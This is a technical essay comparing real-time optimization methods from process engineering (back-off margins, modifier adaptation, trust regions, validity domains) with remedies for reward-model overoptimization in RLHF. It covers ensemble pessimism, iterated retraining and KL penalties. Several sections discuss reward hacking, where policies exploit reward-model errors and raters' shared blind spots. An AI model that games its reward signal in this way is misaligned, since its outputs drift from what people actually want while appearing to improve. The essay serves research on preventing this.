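When the members of an ensemble share mistakes, the spread of their scores understates the ensemble's error. Suppose each member's error has a variance of 25, of which 20 comes from mistakes that all members share and 5 from its own. The average score of five members then has an error variance of 20 + 5/5 = 21, or a standard deviation of about 4.6. The members' scores differ by a standard deviation of only about 2.2, because the shared mistakes shift every score equally. Even with a hundred members, the average would have an error standard deviation of about 4.5, and the spread would still be about 2.2.

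### Choosing how pessimistic to be

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that the three rules are versions of one formula. They imagine an adversary who can make the reward worse than the ensemble suggests, but pays a cost for departing from the ensemble's distribution of scores. The worst the adversary can do is reduce a response's reward to

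r̃ = −β log E[exp(−r/β)],

where the expectation is over the members' scores and β is the price of departing from them. When β is very large, the adversary can change little and r̃ is the mean. When β is close to zero, r̃ is the lowest score. If the scores are normally distributed, r̃ is exactly the mean minus the variance divided by 2β, which is the variance rule with λ = 1/(2β).

For the scores 9, 5 and 1, the formula gives 4.5 at β = 10, 3.99 at β = 5 and 2.1 at β = 1. The first response is worth 4 at any β, so it overtakes the second when β falls to about 5. At β = 1, the variance rule would give −0.3, which is too pessimistic because it is lower than any ensemble member's score.

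Hahami and colleagues still recommend the variance rule for small ensembles, because the finer shape of the distribution is hard to estimate from a few scores. Even the variance estimate has a relative error of about 71 percent with five members, and reducing that to 10 percent would take about 200 members. For errors with heavy tails, they suggest penalties based on quantiles instead.

Their paper is purely theoretical, and it doesn't prove that developers should be pessimistic. With a standard Bayesian argument and no adversary, the same derivation gives the opposite sign, so uncertainty raises a response's effective reward. Developers who choose pessimism guard against overrated responses but risk missing underrated ones. Pessimism also helps only if the spread tracks the reward model's real uncertainty. Hahami and colleagues note that ordinary preference labels make such tracking less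 likely, because they record a preference held with 51 percent confidence in the same way as one held with 99 percent.

### Pessimism without an ensemble

Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, make a single reward model pessimistic by training it against the responses it favors. In each round, best-of-n sampling finds the responses that the current model scores highest. Training then lowers their scores relative to those of a reference policy, while a second term keeps the model in agreement with the human comparisons. Formally, the reward model r minimizes

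[V_r(π_r) − V_r(π_ref)] + β L(r),

where V_r is the average score under r, π_r is best-of-n sampling with r, and L is the error in predicting the comparisons. (Here β sets how strongly the comparisons hold the score up.)

This could help with the response that scored 9, 9, 9. An ensemble contains a few reward models that fit the data, and they may all overrate the same response. Xu and colleagues' method instead searches for a model that fits the data and gives that response a low score. If the comparisons don't show that the response is good, its score can fall even though every ensemble member rated it highly. But if people preferred padded answers in the comparisons, the second term will keep the score high.

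In a test on summarizing Reddit posts, the method raised the share of best-of-n summaries that beat the human-written ones from 32.0 to 39.2 percent. Xu and colleagues also trained a policy by reinforcement learning without a KL penalty. It moved far from the data and still performed well, which suggests that limiting distance from the data can also exclude good policies.

*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) bases a penalty on the data used to fine-tune the language model before reward training. The penalty is large when the reward model's internal features for a response differ from its features for those data in directions where the data vary little. A response with unusual features therefore gets a lower reward even if every reward model would have scored it highly.

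A pessimistic method can also be too cautious. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Wang, Liu and Blanchet, 2026) compares two worst-case methods. Distributionally robust optimization considers every reward within some distance of the learned one and chooses the policy with the highest worst-case value. The paper's alternative minimizes worst-case regret, where regret is the difference in value between the best policy and the chosen policy under the same reward. Regret is the same quantity as the loss in the inequality for the two optimizers.

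Suppose the proxy scores three responses 3, 2 and 0, and its errors on them can add up to at most 2. The two methods assign different probabilities to the responses:

| Policy | Probabilities | Worst-case value | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the top score | 1, 0, 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Best worst-case value | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| Smallest worst-case regret | 0.75, 0.25, 0 | 1.25 | 0.75 |

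The policy with the best worst-case value splits its probability equally between the first two responses, ignoring the proxy's ranking of them. If the first response is really worth 5, this policy's expected value is 3.5, which is 1.5 less than always choosing that response. The regret-based policy also hedges, but gives more probability to the response that the proxy ranks higher. Wang and colleagues prove that the regret-based policy does at least as well as the worst-case policy whenever the proxy ranks the responses correctly, no matter how inaccurate the scores themselves are.

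They tested these methods on a 0.5-billion-parameter policy, using a larger reward model for the gold score. These are the highest gold scores each method reached, as improvements over the starting policy and averaged over five runs:

| Method | Peak gold score |
|---|---|
| Worst-case regret | 1.43 |
| GRPO, an algorithm that compares responses within a group | 1.27 |
| PPO | 1.20 |
| Ensemble mean minus disagreement | 1.00 |
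| Ensemble mean | 0.94 |
| Worst-case value | 0.79 |

Here the ensembles did worse than ordinary PPO with one reward model, which seems to contradict Coste and colleagues. This may be partly because the two papers measured different things. Coste and colleagues compared scores after a fixed amount of training, by which time a policy trained with a single reward model may have been well past its peak. Wang and colleagues compared peak scores, but a developer can't identify the peak without the gold score. A pessimistic method can be the better choice for someone who doesn't know when to stop training, even if its peak is lower. However, the newer test used a small policy, and its gold score came from another reward model of the same general type as the proxy.

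### Capping the components of a reward

Wang and colleagues also list constrained RLHF among the existing safeguards, citing Moskovitz and colleagues (2024). Constrained methods add explicit limits to reward training. These are the constraints g that the usual set-up lacks. They can be used, for example, when a reward combines several components, each of which is informative only up to a certain value.

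Suppose a developer adds a score for correctness to a score for detail, and people's ratings rise with the detail score only up to 5. One answer scores 6 for correctness and 5 for detail, and another scores 3 and 10. The second answer has the higher total, 13 to 11. If the developer caps the detail score at 5, the first answer now has the higher total, 11 to 8. The cap works even if every reward model in an ensemble overrates detail, provided the developer knows which component to cap.

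To find the cap, the developer needs human ratings of answers with different amounts of detail. If the ratings level off somewhere between 5 and 7, a cap of 5 is the cautious choice, for the same reason that engineers stay below an uncertain temperature limit. The right cap may also depend on the other components, since a correct answer may need more detail when the question is hard.

It also matters whether the cap applies to each answer or only to the average. A policy could meet the cap on average and still exceed it half the time, like the furnace wall that alternated between 240 and 260 degrees. Petsagkourakis and colleagues raise this objection against many constrained reinforcement-learning methods. A chance constraint would instead limit the share of answers that exceed the cap.

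### Calibrating the margin

When a back-off is too small in a plant, engineers can measure the resulting violations and increase the back-off. The two bioreactor studies used simulations for this step, and margins set that way can reflect the simulation's errors, as in the example of the furnace with the wrong slope. The advantage of back-off over ensemble pessimism therefore comes mostly from measurements in the plant. Without those measurements, back-off has the same weakness as ensemble pessimism, because a simulated violation rate, like an ensemble's spread, can be small when all the models behind it are wrong.

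A developer could calibrate pessimism in a similar way with fresh human judgments. After optimizing with some λ, the developer would ask people to compare the new policy's answers with the old policy's, and raise λ if they too often preferred the old answer when the pessimistic score favored the new one. Wang and colleagues do something close to this. They set the initial size of the possible errors by comparing the proxy with the gold model on a small set of prompts, and they tune other settings with the gold model's scores. Outside an experiment, people would have to take the gold model's place.

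The judgments also have to cover responses that the optimizer selects, because it tends to pick overrated ones, as it did with the ten furnaces. A margin that is right for 95 percent of responses in general can therefore be wrong for far more than 5 percent of those selected. The back-off procedure avoids this problem by counting violations only after re-optimizing the plant with the new margin.

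Calibrating λ can't correct every error. The response that scored 9, 9, 9 has zero variance, so its penalty is zero at any λ. If people report that such responses are bad, the developer has to add their judgments to the training data or use a penalty that doesn't depend on disagreement. Back-off doesn't have this limitation, because engineers can add 5 degrees to a margin without knowing what caused the overheating.

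## Correction by measurement: modifier adaptation and reward-model retraining

A safety margin keeps the plant far enough from its limits to tolerate the model's error, but doesn't correct it. Modifier adaptation uses plant measurements to correct the error. It adds terms to the model's cost and limits so that their values and slopes match the plant's at the current operating point. The model's parameters stay fixed, whereas the two-step method refits them. AI developers do something similar to modifier adaptation when they retrain a reward model on the current policy's responses, but their measurements come from people.

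### Correcting the value and the slope

Papers on modifier adaptation minimize a cost φ, which is profit with its sign reversed. Let φ̂ be the model's cost and uₖ the plant's settings in round k. In the version that Marchetti and colleagues describe in their 2016 review, the optimizer finds the next settings by minimizing

φ̂(u) + ε + λ(u − uₖ).

Here ε = φ(uₖ) − φ̂(uₖ) is the error in the model's value at the current settings, and λ = ∇φ(uₖ) − ∇φ̂(uₖ) is the error in its slope. Each limit ĝ(u) ≤ 0 gets two corrections of the same kind:

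ĝ(u) + ε_g + λ_g(u − uₖ) ≤ 0.

Operators apply the new settings, wait for the plant to become steady, measure again and recompute the corrections.

Suppose the plant's cost is (u − 3)², the model's is 2(u − 1)², and the plant starts at u = 1, where the model's cost is lowest. The plant's cost there is 4, but the model predicts 0. Correcting only the value adds 4 to the model's cost at every setting. The forecast is then right, but the optimizer chooses 1 again, and it will do so in every later round. Correcting the slope moves the plant toward its optimum:

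| Current setting | Plant's slope | Model's slope | λ | Next setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4 | 0 | −4 | 2 |
| 2 | −2 | 4 | −6 | 2.5 |
| 2.5 | −1 | 6 | −7 | 2.75 |

Each round halves the distance to 3 because the model's cost curves twice as sharply as the plant's. In general, if the cost's second derivative is a for the plant and b for the model, one round multiplies the distance from the optimum by 1 − a/b.

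With a model cost of 0.5(u − 1)², this factor is −1, and the settings alternate between 1 and 5 forever. Engineers prevent this with a filter, which moves the plant only a fraction K of the way to the computed settings. The factor becomes 1 − Ka/b. With K = 0.5 it is zero, so the plant goes from 1 to 3 in one step and stays there. Engineers don't know a in advance, so they usually choose a small K, which slows progress. A filter also makes the scheme less sensitive to measurement noise.

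### What convergence guarantees

At a plant's optimum, no small change can lower the cost without breaking a limit. The first-order optimality conditions, also called the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker conditions, express this with a multiplier μᵢ for each limit:

gᵢ(u) ≤ 0, μᵢ ≥ 0, μᵢgᵢ(u) = 0, and ∇φ(u) + Σ μᵢ∇gᵢ(u) = 0.

The main theorem about modifier adaptation is that if the settings converge to a point that satisfies these conditions for the corrected model, the point also satisfies them for the plant. The conditions depend only on the model's values and slopes, which the corrections make equal to the plant's at that point, apart from an irrelevant constant in the cost. The proof doesn't depend on the model's structure, so the theorem holds even if the model omits a reaction. Marchetti and colleagues report that all six variants tried on the Williams-Otto reactor reached the plant's optimum, which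 the two-step method missed. The variants differed mainly in speed.

The theorem doesn't guarantee that the settings will converge, or that the plant will stay within its limits on the way. It also assumes exact slopes.

Model adequacy is much easier to achieve with modifier adaptation than with the two-step method, where the Williams-Otto model had to satisfy four equations with two parameters. The slopes now match automatically, so the model only needs the right kind of curvature at the plant's optimum, in the directions that the active limits leave free. Any strictly convex model has this curvature. In *Modifier Adaptation as a Feedback Control Scheme*, Marchetti, de Avila Ferreira and colleagues (2020) conclude that the model's accuracy is secondary, because the method works like a feedback controller that drives the plant's slope to zero. A better model still needs fewer rounds, and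 a perfect one would need no correction.

### When a limit determines the answer

The furnace with the 250-degree wall needs only a value correction, even with the optimistic model, which predicts a wall temperature of 150 + 0.95u instead of 150 + u.

| Round | Throughput | Uncorrected prediction | Measured temperature | Correction for next round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 105.3 | 250.0 | 255.3 | 5.3 |
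| 2 | 99.7 | 244.7 | 249.7 | 5.0 |
| 3 | 100.0 | 245.0 | 250.0 | 5.0 |

The model's slope is still wrong in the third round, but this hardly matters because each round reduces the remaining error to about 5 percent of its previous size. Engineers call this method constraint adaptation, and it needs no experiments beyond normal operation. The first round still overheats the wall, so a plant that can't tolerate even one violation also needs a back-off.

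Constraint adaptation is sure to reach the optimum only if there are as many active limits as inputs and the model identifies the right ones. In the two-product plant from the discussion of linear programs, an optimizer with the furnace limit set at 33 instead of 30 would measure an overload of 3 and move to the best plan, (8, 6), in the next round. But if it priced the second product at 0.6 instead of 3, correcting the limits would leave it at (10, 0), because it already predicts every limit correctly there. It would need a slope correction to add the missing 2.4 per ton.

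The 2020 paper reports a test of constraint adaptation on a commercial fuel cell with four inputs. Earlier calculations had indicated that four constraints would determine the best operating point. The optimizer used a simplified model and updated its corrections every five minutes. At a constant output of 1 kilowatt, electrical efficiency rose from about 55 to 64 percent. When the researchers raised the demand to 1.25 and then 1.5 kilowatts, different constraints became active, and the optimizer found them without anyone specifying which they were. The efficiency gain is relative to the fuel cell's initial settings, so it doesn't show how another optimizer would have done.

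### Testing a step before accepting it

The model is reliable only near the point where engineers corrected it, and a filter doesn't check whether a step helped. Trust-region methods, which minimize functions through repeated local approximations, include this check. *On the Equivalence Between the Modifier-Adaptation and Trust-Region Frameworks* (Bunin, 2014) shows that basic modifier adaptation is a trust-region method without its safeguards, at least when the problem has no constraints.

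The safeguards work as follows. The optimizer may search only within a certain radius of the best accepted point. The plant tries the proposed settings, and engineers calculate

ρ = (actual fall in cost) / (predicted fall in cost).

If ρ is above a small threshold, such as 0.1, the new point replaces the old one. Otherwise the plant goes back to the old point and the radius shrinks. If ρ is high, the radius can grow. The radius depends on how well the model has just predicted the plant's behavior, unlike a fixed limit on distance from the data.

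Take the plant cost (u − 3)² again, now with a model cost of 0.25(u − 1)². Without safeguards, the settings go from 1 to 9, −15 and 57. With an initial radius of 8, halved after each rejection, the third attempt succeeds:

| Radius | Proposed setting | Predicted fall | Actual fall | ρ | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 9 | 16 | −32 | −2 | Go back to 1 |
| 4 | 5 | 12 | 0 | 0 | Go back to 1 |
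| 2 | 3 | 7 | 4 | 0.57 | Accept |

Bunin proves that this version drives the slope of the plant's cost to zero from any starting point if the cost is smooth, has a lower bound and doesn't curve too sharply. The proof covers problems without constraints and assumes exact values and slopes, a setting Bunin describes as very idealized. The plant also has to run at bad settings before anyone can reject them. In the example, it runs at u = 9, where the cost is 36, nine times the starting cost. Marchetti and colleagues note that measurements from rejected steps can still help estimate slopes.

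### The price of a slope

Slopes have to be estimated from experiments because no instrument measures them directly. The simplest method is to change one input slightly, wait for the plant to become steady, measure the cost and limits, and repeat for every other input. The number of experiments grows linearly with the number of inputs. If a plant takes four hours to settle, one round, including a baseline run, takes 12 hours with two inputs and almost a week with 40.

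Noise makes this harder. For the cost (u − 3)², suppose each measurement is wrong by up to 0.1. If engineers change u by h, the error in the estimated slope can be as large as

h + 0.2/h.

The first term comes from the curvature of the cost and the second from the noise. A small step amplifies the noise, while a large one averages the slope over too wide a range. The best step is about 0.45, and even then the error in the estimated slope can reach 0.89. The scheme could therefore stop 0.45 away from the optimum, where the cost is 0.2 higher. This increase is no more than the largest possible noise in the difference between two measurements, so it is small if the instruments have little noise.

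Past operating points can provide slope estimates without extra experiments if they are far enough apart and don't all lie along the same line. Some versions of this approach add a constraint that keeps the next point from lining up with earlier ones, which sacrifices some profit to get better slope estimates. *Real-Time Optimization Meets Bayesian Optimization and Derivative-Free Optimization* avoids separate slope estimates by fitting a Gaussian process to the difference between plant and model. Far from any measurement, the correction returns to a constant offset, so the physical model's slopes are unchanged there.

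Even so, most of the case studies in the 2016 review have fewer than five inputs. Five of the studies used real equipment, and only one of those was in industry. Modifier adaptation is therefore much better supported by theory and simulation than by results from operating plants.

### Measuring only the directions that matter

Directional modifier adaptation measures slopes in a few chosen directions and uses the model's slopes in all the others. Suppose the model's slopes for two inputs are 4 and 1, and engineers measure only the first, which turns out to be −2. They then correct the model to slopes of −2 and 1. The directions can also be combinations of inputs. If U is a matrix whose columns are perpendicular unit vectors in the chosen directions, and m contains the slopes measured along them, the estimated gradient (as a row vector) is

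∇φ̂(I − UUᵀ) + mUᵀ.

The guarantee is therefore weaker. If the scheme converges, no small change in the chosen directions can improve the plant, but a change in another direction might.

Engineers choose the directions by varying the model's uncertain parameters and seeing where the calculated slopes change most. This works well when the parameters are the main source of error. A reaction missing from the model could affect a direction that no parameter influences, and the analysis would overlook that direction.

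Researchers in Lausanne tested the method on a power kite, a technology for generating electricity from wind. A 2.5-square-meter kite flew figures of eight on a 35-meter line, and they aimed to maximize the tension in the line. The path was described by 40 inputs, which the sensitivity analysis reduced to two directions, roughly the height and the curvature of the path. Because the wind varied so much, the optimizer averaged the tension over seven loops before each update. Average tension rose from about 80 to about 135 kilograms, according to the 2020 paper by Marchetti and colleagues.

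The kite flew a fixed path before and after the optimizer ran, and the tension was about 80 kilograms each time, so a change in the wind is unlikely to explain the improvement. But the fixed path was rather high and narrow, and a better starting path would have left less room for improvement.

### New comparisons from the current policy

The counterpart in AI is iterated RLHF. In each round, developers collect new comparisons of the current policy's responses, train a new reward model on them, and use it to train the policy.

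A plant operating at one point gives no information about slopes, but a policy varies its own output. Suppose it answers a prompt with A with probability p and with B otherwise. Its expected reward is p r(A) + (1 − p) r(B), and the slope of this in p is r(A) − r(B), which comparing A with B helps to estimate. For a full language model, the slope of the expected reward likewise depends only on the rewards of responses that the policy produces, weighted by how often it produces them. A reward model that scores those responses correctly gives the right direction for the next update, even if it is wrong about all others.

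This gives a rough equivalent of the convergence theorem. If the policy stops changing, and the latest reward model matches people's judgments of the policy's responses, the policy satisfies the first-order conditions for the reward behind those judgments. As in a plant, the process may not settle. Retraining also fits the reward model to noisy data, so the match is never exact.

Gao and colleagues used their curve for reinforcement learning, R(d) = d(α − β log d), to predict the benefit of retraining. Suppose the policy covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model in each. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, the total gain in gold reward is k times the gain from a distance of d/k:

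d(α − β log d) + βd log k.

Retraining therefore adds βd log k. It doesn't change the α term, so it doesn't reduce the loss from selecting for noise. With the earlier illustrative values (α = 0.4, β = 0.16 and d = 4.48), one round gains 0.72 and four rounds covering the same total distance gain 1.71. If each of the four rounds went the full 4.48, the total would be 2.87. The formula can't hold for every k, since it predicts that reward grows without limit as the rounds get shorter. Gao and colleagues say it must fail below some minimum distance.

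### Four rounds in an experiment

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of RLHF on a policy with 410 million parameters. In each round, a gold model with 7 billion parameters labeled comparisons on 1,000 instructions. Most of the reward models had 70 million parameters, and they repeated nearly every experiment with eight random seeds.

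Retraining the reward model reduced overoptimization. In the first round, gold reward fell below zero once the policy had moved more than about 200 nats. When each round's training started from the original policy, gold reward in the fourth round stayed positive even at large distances, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was narrower. But most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and a little overoptimization remained in the fourth whatever the researchers tried.

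Some of the benefit came from where the comparisons were collected, and some from their number. When Wolf and colleagues trained the reward model only on the latest round's comparisons, it had no more data than in the first round, yet the policy did substantially better. Pooling every round's comparisons worked best, particularly between 50 and 200 nats. This is partly because pooling provided more data, but old comparisons probably also remain useful because a policy that restarts from the beginning passes through the region they describe.

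The choice of starting policy mattered just as much. Restarting from the original policy in each round was the most reliable. When each round continued from the last policy, average gold reward never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to a loss of variety in the policy's responses. When a policy writes nearly the same response each time, people have little to compare. Starting each round partway between the last policy and that policy's own starting point brought steady improvement but couldn't correct the runs that had gone furthest wrong.

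The experiment supports the direction of Gao and colleagues' prediction but not its form. The formula predicts that every full round adds the same amount, but the measured improvements shrank. This isn't a clean test, because the most successful method restarts the policy, so its distances don't add up as the formula assumes. The runs that continued from the previous policy come closer to that assumption, and they failed. However, they had already overoptimized in the first round, and the formula predicts a loss if a round goes far enough. The formula doesn't account for lasting damage, since it treats each round as a fresh start with the same α and β.

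Trust-region methods deal with this problem by returning to the last accepted point after a bad step. A developer could do the same by asking people to compare the new policy's responses with the old policy's. Suppose the reward model predicts that the new policy will win 80 percent of these comparisons, but the policy wins only 55 percent. The actual gain over an even split is 5 points and the predicted gain is 30, so their ratio ρ is about 0.17. If ρ were near zero or negative, the developer would restore the old policy's weights and keep the next policy closer to it. Testing a step is safer here than in a plant, because people can judge the responses before anyone relies on them.

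### Correcting the reward model with fewer labels

New comparisons are slow and expensive to collect, so researchers have tried to make better use of old ones. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) starts from a result similar to the failure of the two-step method. If no setting of the reward model's weights reproduces people's preferences exactly, the weights that best fit the first policy's responses are generally not the best for a later policy's. Even unlimited comparisons from the first policy wouldn't fix this. The policy's updates then generally point in the wrong direction, and training may not reach the best policy.

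Their remedy is to retrain the reward model on the old comparisons, giving more weight to those that the current policy would be likely to produce. The weight of a pair of responses y₁ and y₂ is

w = [π(y₁) π(y₂)] / [π₁(y₁) π₁(y₂)],

where π is the current policy and π₁ is the one that wrote them. If the current policy is three times as likely to write one response and twice as likely to write the other, the pair counts six times. In tests on summarization and chatbot tasks, Ackermann and colleagues report significantly better results than with standard RLHF, without any new labels.

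But the weights can become extreme. If the current policy makes each word of a 200-word response just 5 percent more likely, the whole response becomes about 17,000 times as likely. A few comparisons can then dominate the training. Ackermann and colleagues prove an error bound that grows in proportion to the largest possible weight. If that weight rises tenfold, keeping the bound's sampling-error term constant takes a hundred times as many comparisons. Raising the weights to a power below one makes them less extreme but brings back some of the bias. Reweighting also can't supply judgments about kinds of responses that nobody has compared. It resembles refitting a plant model to the historical data closest to today's settings, which may be useful but doesn't replace a new measurement.

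A closer counterpart of directional modifier adaptation would keep the reward model and use a small number of new labels to correct how it scores a few features, such as length. Suppose the reward model adds 0.2 for every extra 100 words, but at the current policy's typical length people's preferences imply a deduction of 0.1. Under the standard formula for converting reward differences into probabilities, the reward model predicts that people will choose the longer of two answers that differ only by 100 words 55 percent of the time, but they actually choose it 47.5 percent of the time. The correction would subtract 0.3 per 100 words.

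About 180 comparisons would make that gap twice its standard error. Showing that longer answers are actually worse, which means distinguishing 47.5 percent from 50, would take about 1,600. Using pairs that differ by 400 words would reduce that to about 100, but would measure only the average effect over a wide range of lengths. Engineers face the same compromise when they choose the step h. Like its plant version, the method would also leave errors in features that nobody thought to check.

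### When the labels are wrong

All these methods move the optimizer toward whatever measures best. In a plant, the measurements are usually close to what the company cares about, because instruments record yield and temperature and the prices are known. Random errors average out, and engineers can find a constant error by comparing instruments. Without that check, a plant has the same problem as a language model. If the thermometer on the furnace wall reads 5 degrees too low, constraint adaptation will hold the reading at 250 and the wall at 255.

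Human labels are less reliable than plant measurements. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* describes true preferences as expensive, noisy and hard to observe. More labels reduce the noise but don't help if raters consistently prefer something other than what the developer wants, for example because confident answers seem more accurate than they are. Retraining then replaces the reward model's error with the raters' error. As with the error in the reactor model, the policy ends up at its true optimum only if the raters' bias is flat there.

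The earlier example shows what this can do. Suppose the true cost is still (u − 3)², but the labels favor u = 5, as if the cost were (u − 5)². With the model cost 2(u − 1)² and perfect slope corrections, the results are:

| Round | Setting | Cost according to the labels | True cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 16 | 4 |
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 0.25 | 2.25 |
| Limit | 5 | 0 | 4 |

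The first correction happens to reach the true optimum. Each later round makes the result worse while the labels show steady improvement, and the true cost ends up back where it started. The trust-region test would accept all of these steps, because it measures the actual improvement with the same labels.

Wolf and colleagues' experiment couldn't reveal this problem, since the gold model that labeled the comparisons also graded the results. The experiment shows that retraining can bring a policy closer to its labels. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* argues that policies and evaluators that adapt to each other often settle on shared blind spots. Testing that claim requires a second measurement that doesn't share the raters' errors. A developer can run generated code on tests not used in training, and an expert can spend an hour checking the sources for a factual answer. Such checks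 are too slow to label a training set, but a few hundred of them after each round would show whether the results were still improving by a standard other than the raters' own.

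## Limits on leaving the data: validity domains and divergence penalties

Correcting a model takes new measurements, which may be slow or expensive. Without them, engineers can still restrict the optimizer to settings the existing data cover. In the plant whose profit is 100 + 10x − x³, the optimizer followed the straight-line model to x = 4, and profit fell from 100 to 76. If engineers forbid settings above x = 0.5, where the data end, the optimizer stops there and the plant earns 104.9. That is less than the maximum of 112 but more than the 100 it earned before optimization.

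A data-driven model's validity domain is the region where it has enough training data to be trusted. The domain is an interval when there is only one setting, but engineers have to work out its shape when there are several. AI developers usually penalize the policy for moving away from the reference policy instead of drawing a boundary of this kind. The penalty limits extrapolation more weakly than a boundary would.

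### Drawing a boundary around plant data

Engineers usually limit the optimizer to a box, with separate upper and lower bounds for each input. Suppose operators always raise the coolant flow along with the feed, so that the data lie along a diagonal from (0, 0) to (10, 10). The box admits a feed of 10 with no coolant, which nobody has tried and which might well overheat the reactor. The convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains all the data, excludes that point and can be imposed through linear constraints. But the hull also includes any gaps in the data. If a reactor has run only near 70 degrees in winter and near 90 in summer, the hull still includes 80 degrees.

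Schweidtmann, Weber and colleagues (2020), in *Obey validity limits of data-driven models*, look for such gaps before choosing a boundary. Their method has three steps:

1. Draw a ball around every data point and let all the balls grow together. Balls that touch join into clusters, and a ring of touching balls encloses a hole until they grow large enough to fill it. Clusters and holes that last over a wide range of sizes are probably real features of the data. Mathematicians call this analysis persistent homology.
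2. If it finds holes or separate clusters, train a one-class support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that learns a boundary from valid examples alone. Otherwise, use the convex hull.
3. Optimize the model with that boundary as a constraint.

The SVM admits a point x if

Σ αᵢ exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²) ≥ ρ,

where the xᵢ are data points and training sets the weights αᵢ and the threshold ρ. Each data point adds to the sum for points near it, and γ determines how quickly that contribution fades. Take one data point at 70 degrees and one at 90, each with a weight of one half. If γ is 0.02, the sum is 0.50 at 70 degrees and 0.14 at 80, so a threshold between those values excludes the gap. If γ is 0.002, the sum is 0.72 at 70 degrees and 0.82 at 80, so the gap looks safer than the data. (The paper describes the effects of large and small γ the wrong way round.) Schweidtmann and colleagues note that choosing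 γ automatically is difficult.

### How the boundaries performed

They compared the two boundaries on eight two-dimensional data sets. For each, they trained a neural network to imitate a known function, then searched for the point where the network's prediction was lowest. The errors below are the gaps between the network's prediction and the true function at the chosen point:

| Shape of the data | Gap found in step 1? | Error with hull | Error with SVM |
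|---|---|---|---|
| Banana | No | 8.52 | 0.11 |
| Two circles | Yes | 3.65 | 0.01 |
| Box | No | 2.14 | 0.07 |
| Box with a hole | Yes | 1.65 | 0.70 |
| Circle with a hole | Yes | 0.41 | 0.02 |
| Two ovals | Yes | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Oval | No | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| Second box | No | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The hull around the banana-shaped data let the optimizer choose a point outside the data, where the network predicted −5.2 and the true value was about 3.3. A few outlying points had stretched the hull for the first box.

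In these examples, always using the SVM would have been safer than following the three-step method. A banana is a single cluster without a hole, so step 1 detects no problem and step 2 selects the hull, which gives the largest error in the table. The same happens with the first box. Schweidtmann and colleagues acknowledge that their test can show that a hull is unsuitable but not that it is suitable.

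Their industrial example is a unit that recovers sulfur from refinery gases. Two neural networks, trained on about 9,000 samples from a plant in Priolo, Italy, predict how much hydrogen sulfide and sulfur dioxide remain in the outgoing gas. The networks' 20 inputs are five gas and air flows, each measured at four times. The optimizer sets one of these inputs, the current secondary air flow, to bring the two gases to a ratio of two to one. In step 1, the researchers found several holes and a separate cluster, so they used an SVM. For one operating point from the plant's history, the optimizer chose a scaled air flow of 0.266, with a predicted imbalance of 0.000013.

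Schweidtmann and colleagues report no solution without the limit, so the example can't show whether the limit changed the air flow. The limit can't have made the networks' forecast much worse, since the imbalance can't go below zero. Without the limit, the optimizer might have found an equally good forecast at an air flow far from the data. Schweidtmann and colleagues also had no physical model of the plant to test the chosen setting on. The example does show that the method can handle industrial data quickly, since the optimization took a third of a second.

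A hull would have been a poor choice with 20 inputs even if the data had no holes. Suppose each of D inputs varies independently with a standard normal distribution. A typical new point from the same distribution lies about √D from the center, and the hull can contain it only if some data point lies at least that far out in the same direction. With 9,000 data points and two inputs, about 700 points do. With 20 inputs, the expected number is 0.03, so the hull almost certainly excludes the new point. It would still include any hole in the middle of the data. Being inside the hull is then a poor guide to whether there are data nearby. The problem is milder when inputs are correlated, like the sulfur unit's repeated measurements of the same flows.

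### A penalty on average distance

A response is a long piece of text, and drawing a hull around the responses in a set of comparisons would be hopeless. Developers use the reference policy as a substitute for the boundary. The comparisons often come from that policy, so the reward model has probably seen responses similar to the ones it writes often. Training then maximizes

E[r̂(y)] − β KL(π‖π_ref),

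where r̂ is the proxy reward and β sets the strength of the penalty. Alternatively, developers can set a budget K for the divergence, which Aouad and colleagues recommend increasing with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. That rule counts comparisons without regard to where they lie, whereas a plant's boundary moves only when data arrive from somewhere new.

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty acted like early stopping. At any given divergence, policies trained with a penalty had higher proxy rewards than policies trained without one, but not measurably higher gold rewards, so the penalty widened the gap between the two. Gao and colleagues warn that this result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, the settings of the training algorithm. They also point out that PPO already implicitly penalizes moving away from a recent version of the policy. That penalty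 seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit one on distance from the starting policy, and they don't know why.

Early stopping is still useful to a developer who can't see the gold reward. But a better boundary led the optimizer to a better point in the plant tests, whereas Gao and colleagues' penalty affected how far the policy moved without improving the gold reward at a given distance.

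### One percent of the answers

A hull excludes a point completely. KL divergence is an average, so a policy can give a very unusual response occasionally at little cost. Suppose the reference policy writes a certain response once in a million times, and training raises its probability to 1 percent, lowering all the others in proportion. The divergence is

0.01 log(0.01/0.000001) + 0.99 log 0.99 ≈ 0.08 nats.

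That is tiny compared with the 1.4 nats of choosing the best of ten samples. Another measure, the chi-squared divergence, squares the probability ratios:

χ² = Σ π(y)²/π_ref(y) − 1.

For the same change it is about 100. The difference grows as the response becomes rarer:

| Reference probability | New probability | KL (nats) | Chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a thousand | 1% | 0.01 | 0.08 |
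| 1 in a million | 1% | 0.08 | 100 |
| 1 in a billion | 1% | 0.15 | 100,000 |

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that KL penalties are too weak for this reason. They measure how well the reference policy's data cover a new policy by averaging π/π_ref over the new policy's responses. This average, the coverage coefficient, equals one plus the chi-squared divergence. It limits how much harm the reward model's errors can do, because by the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality

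average |error| under π ≤ √(coverage coefficient × average error² under π_ref).

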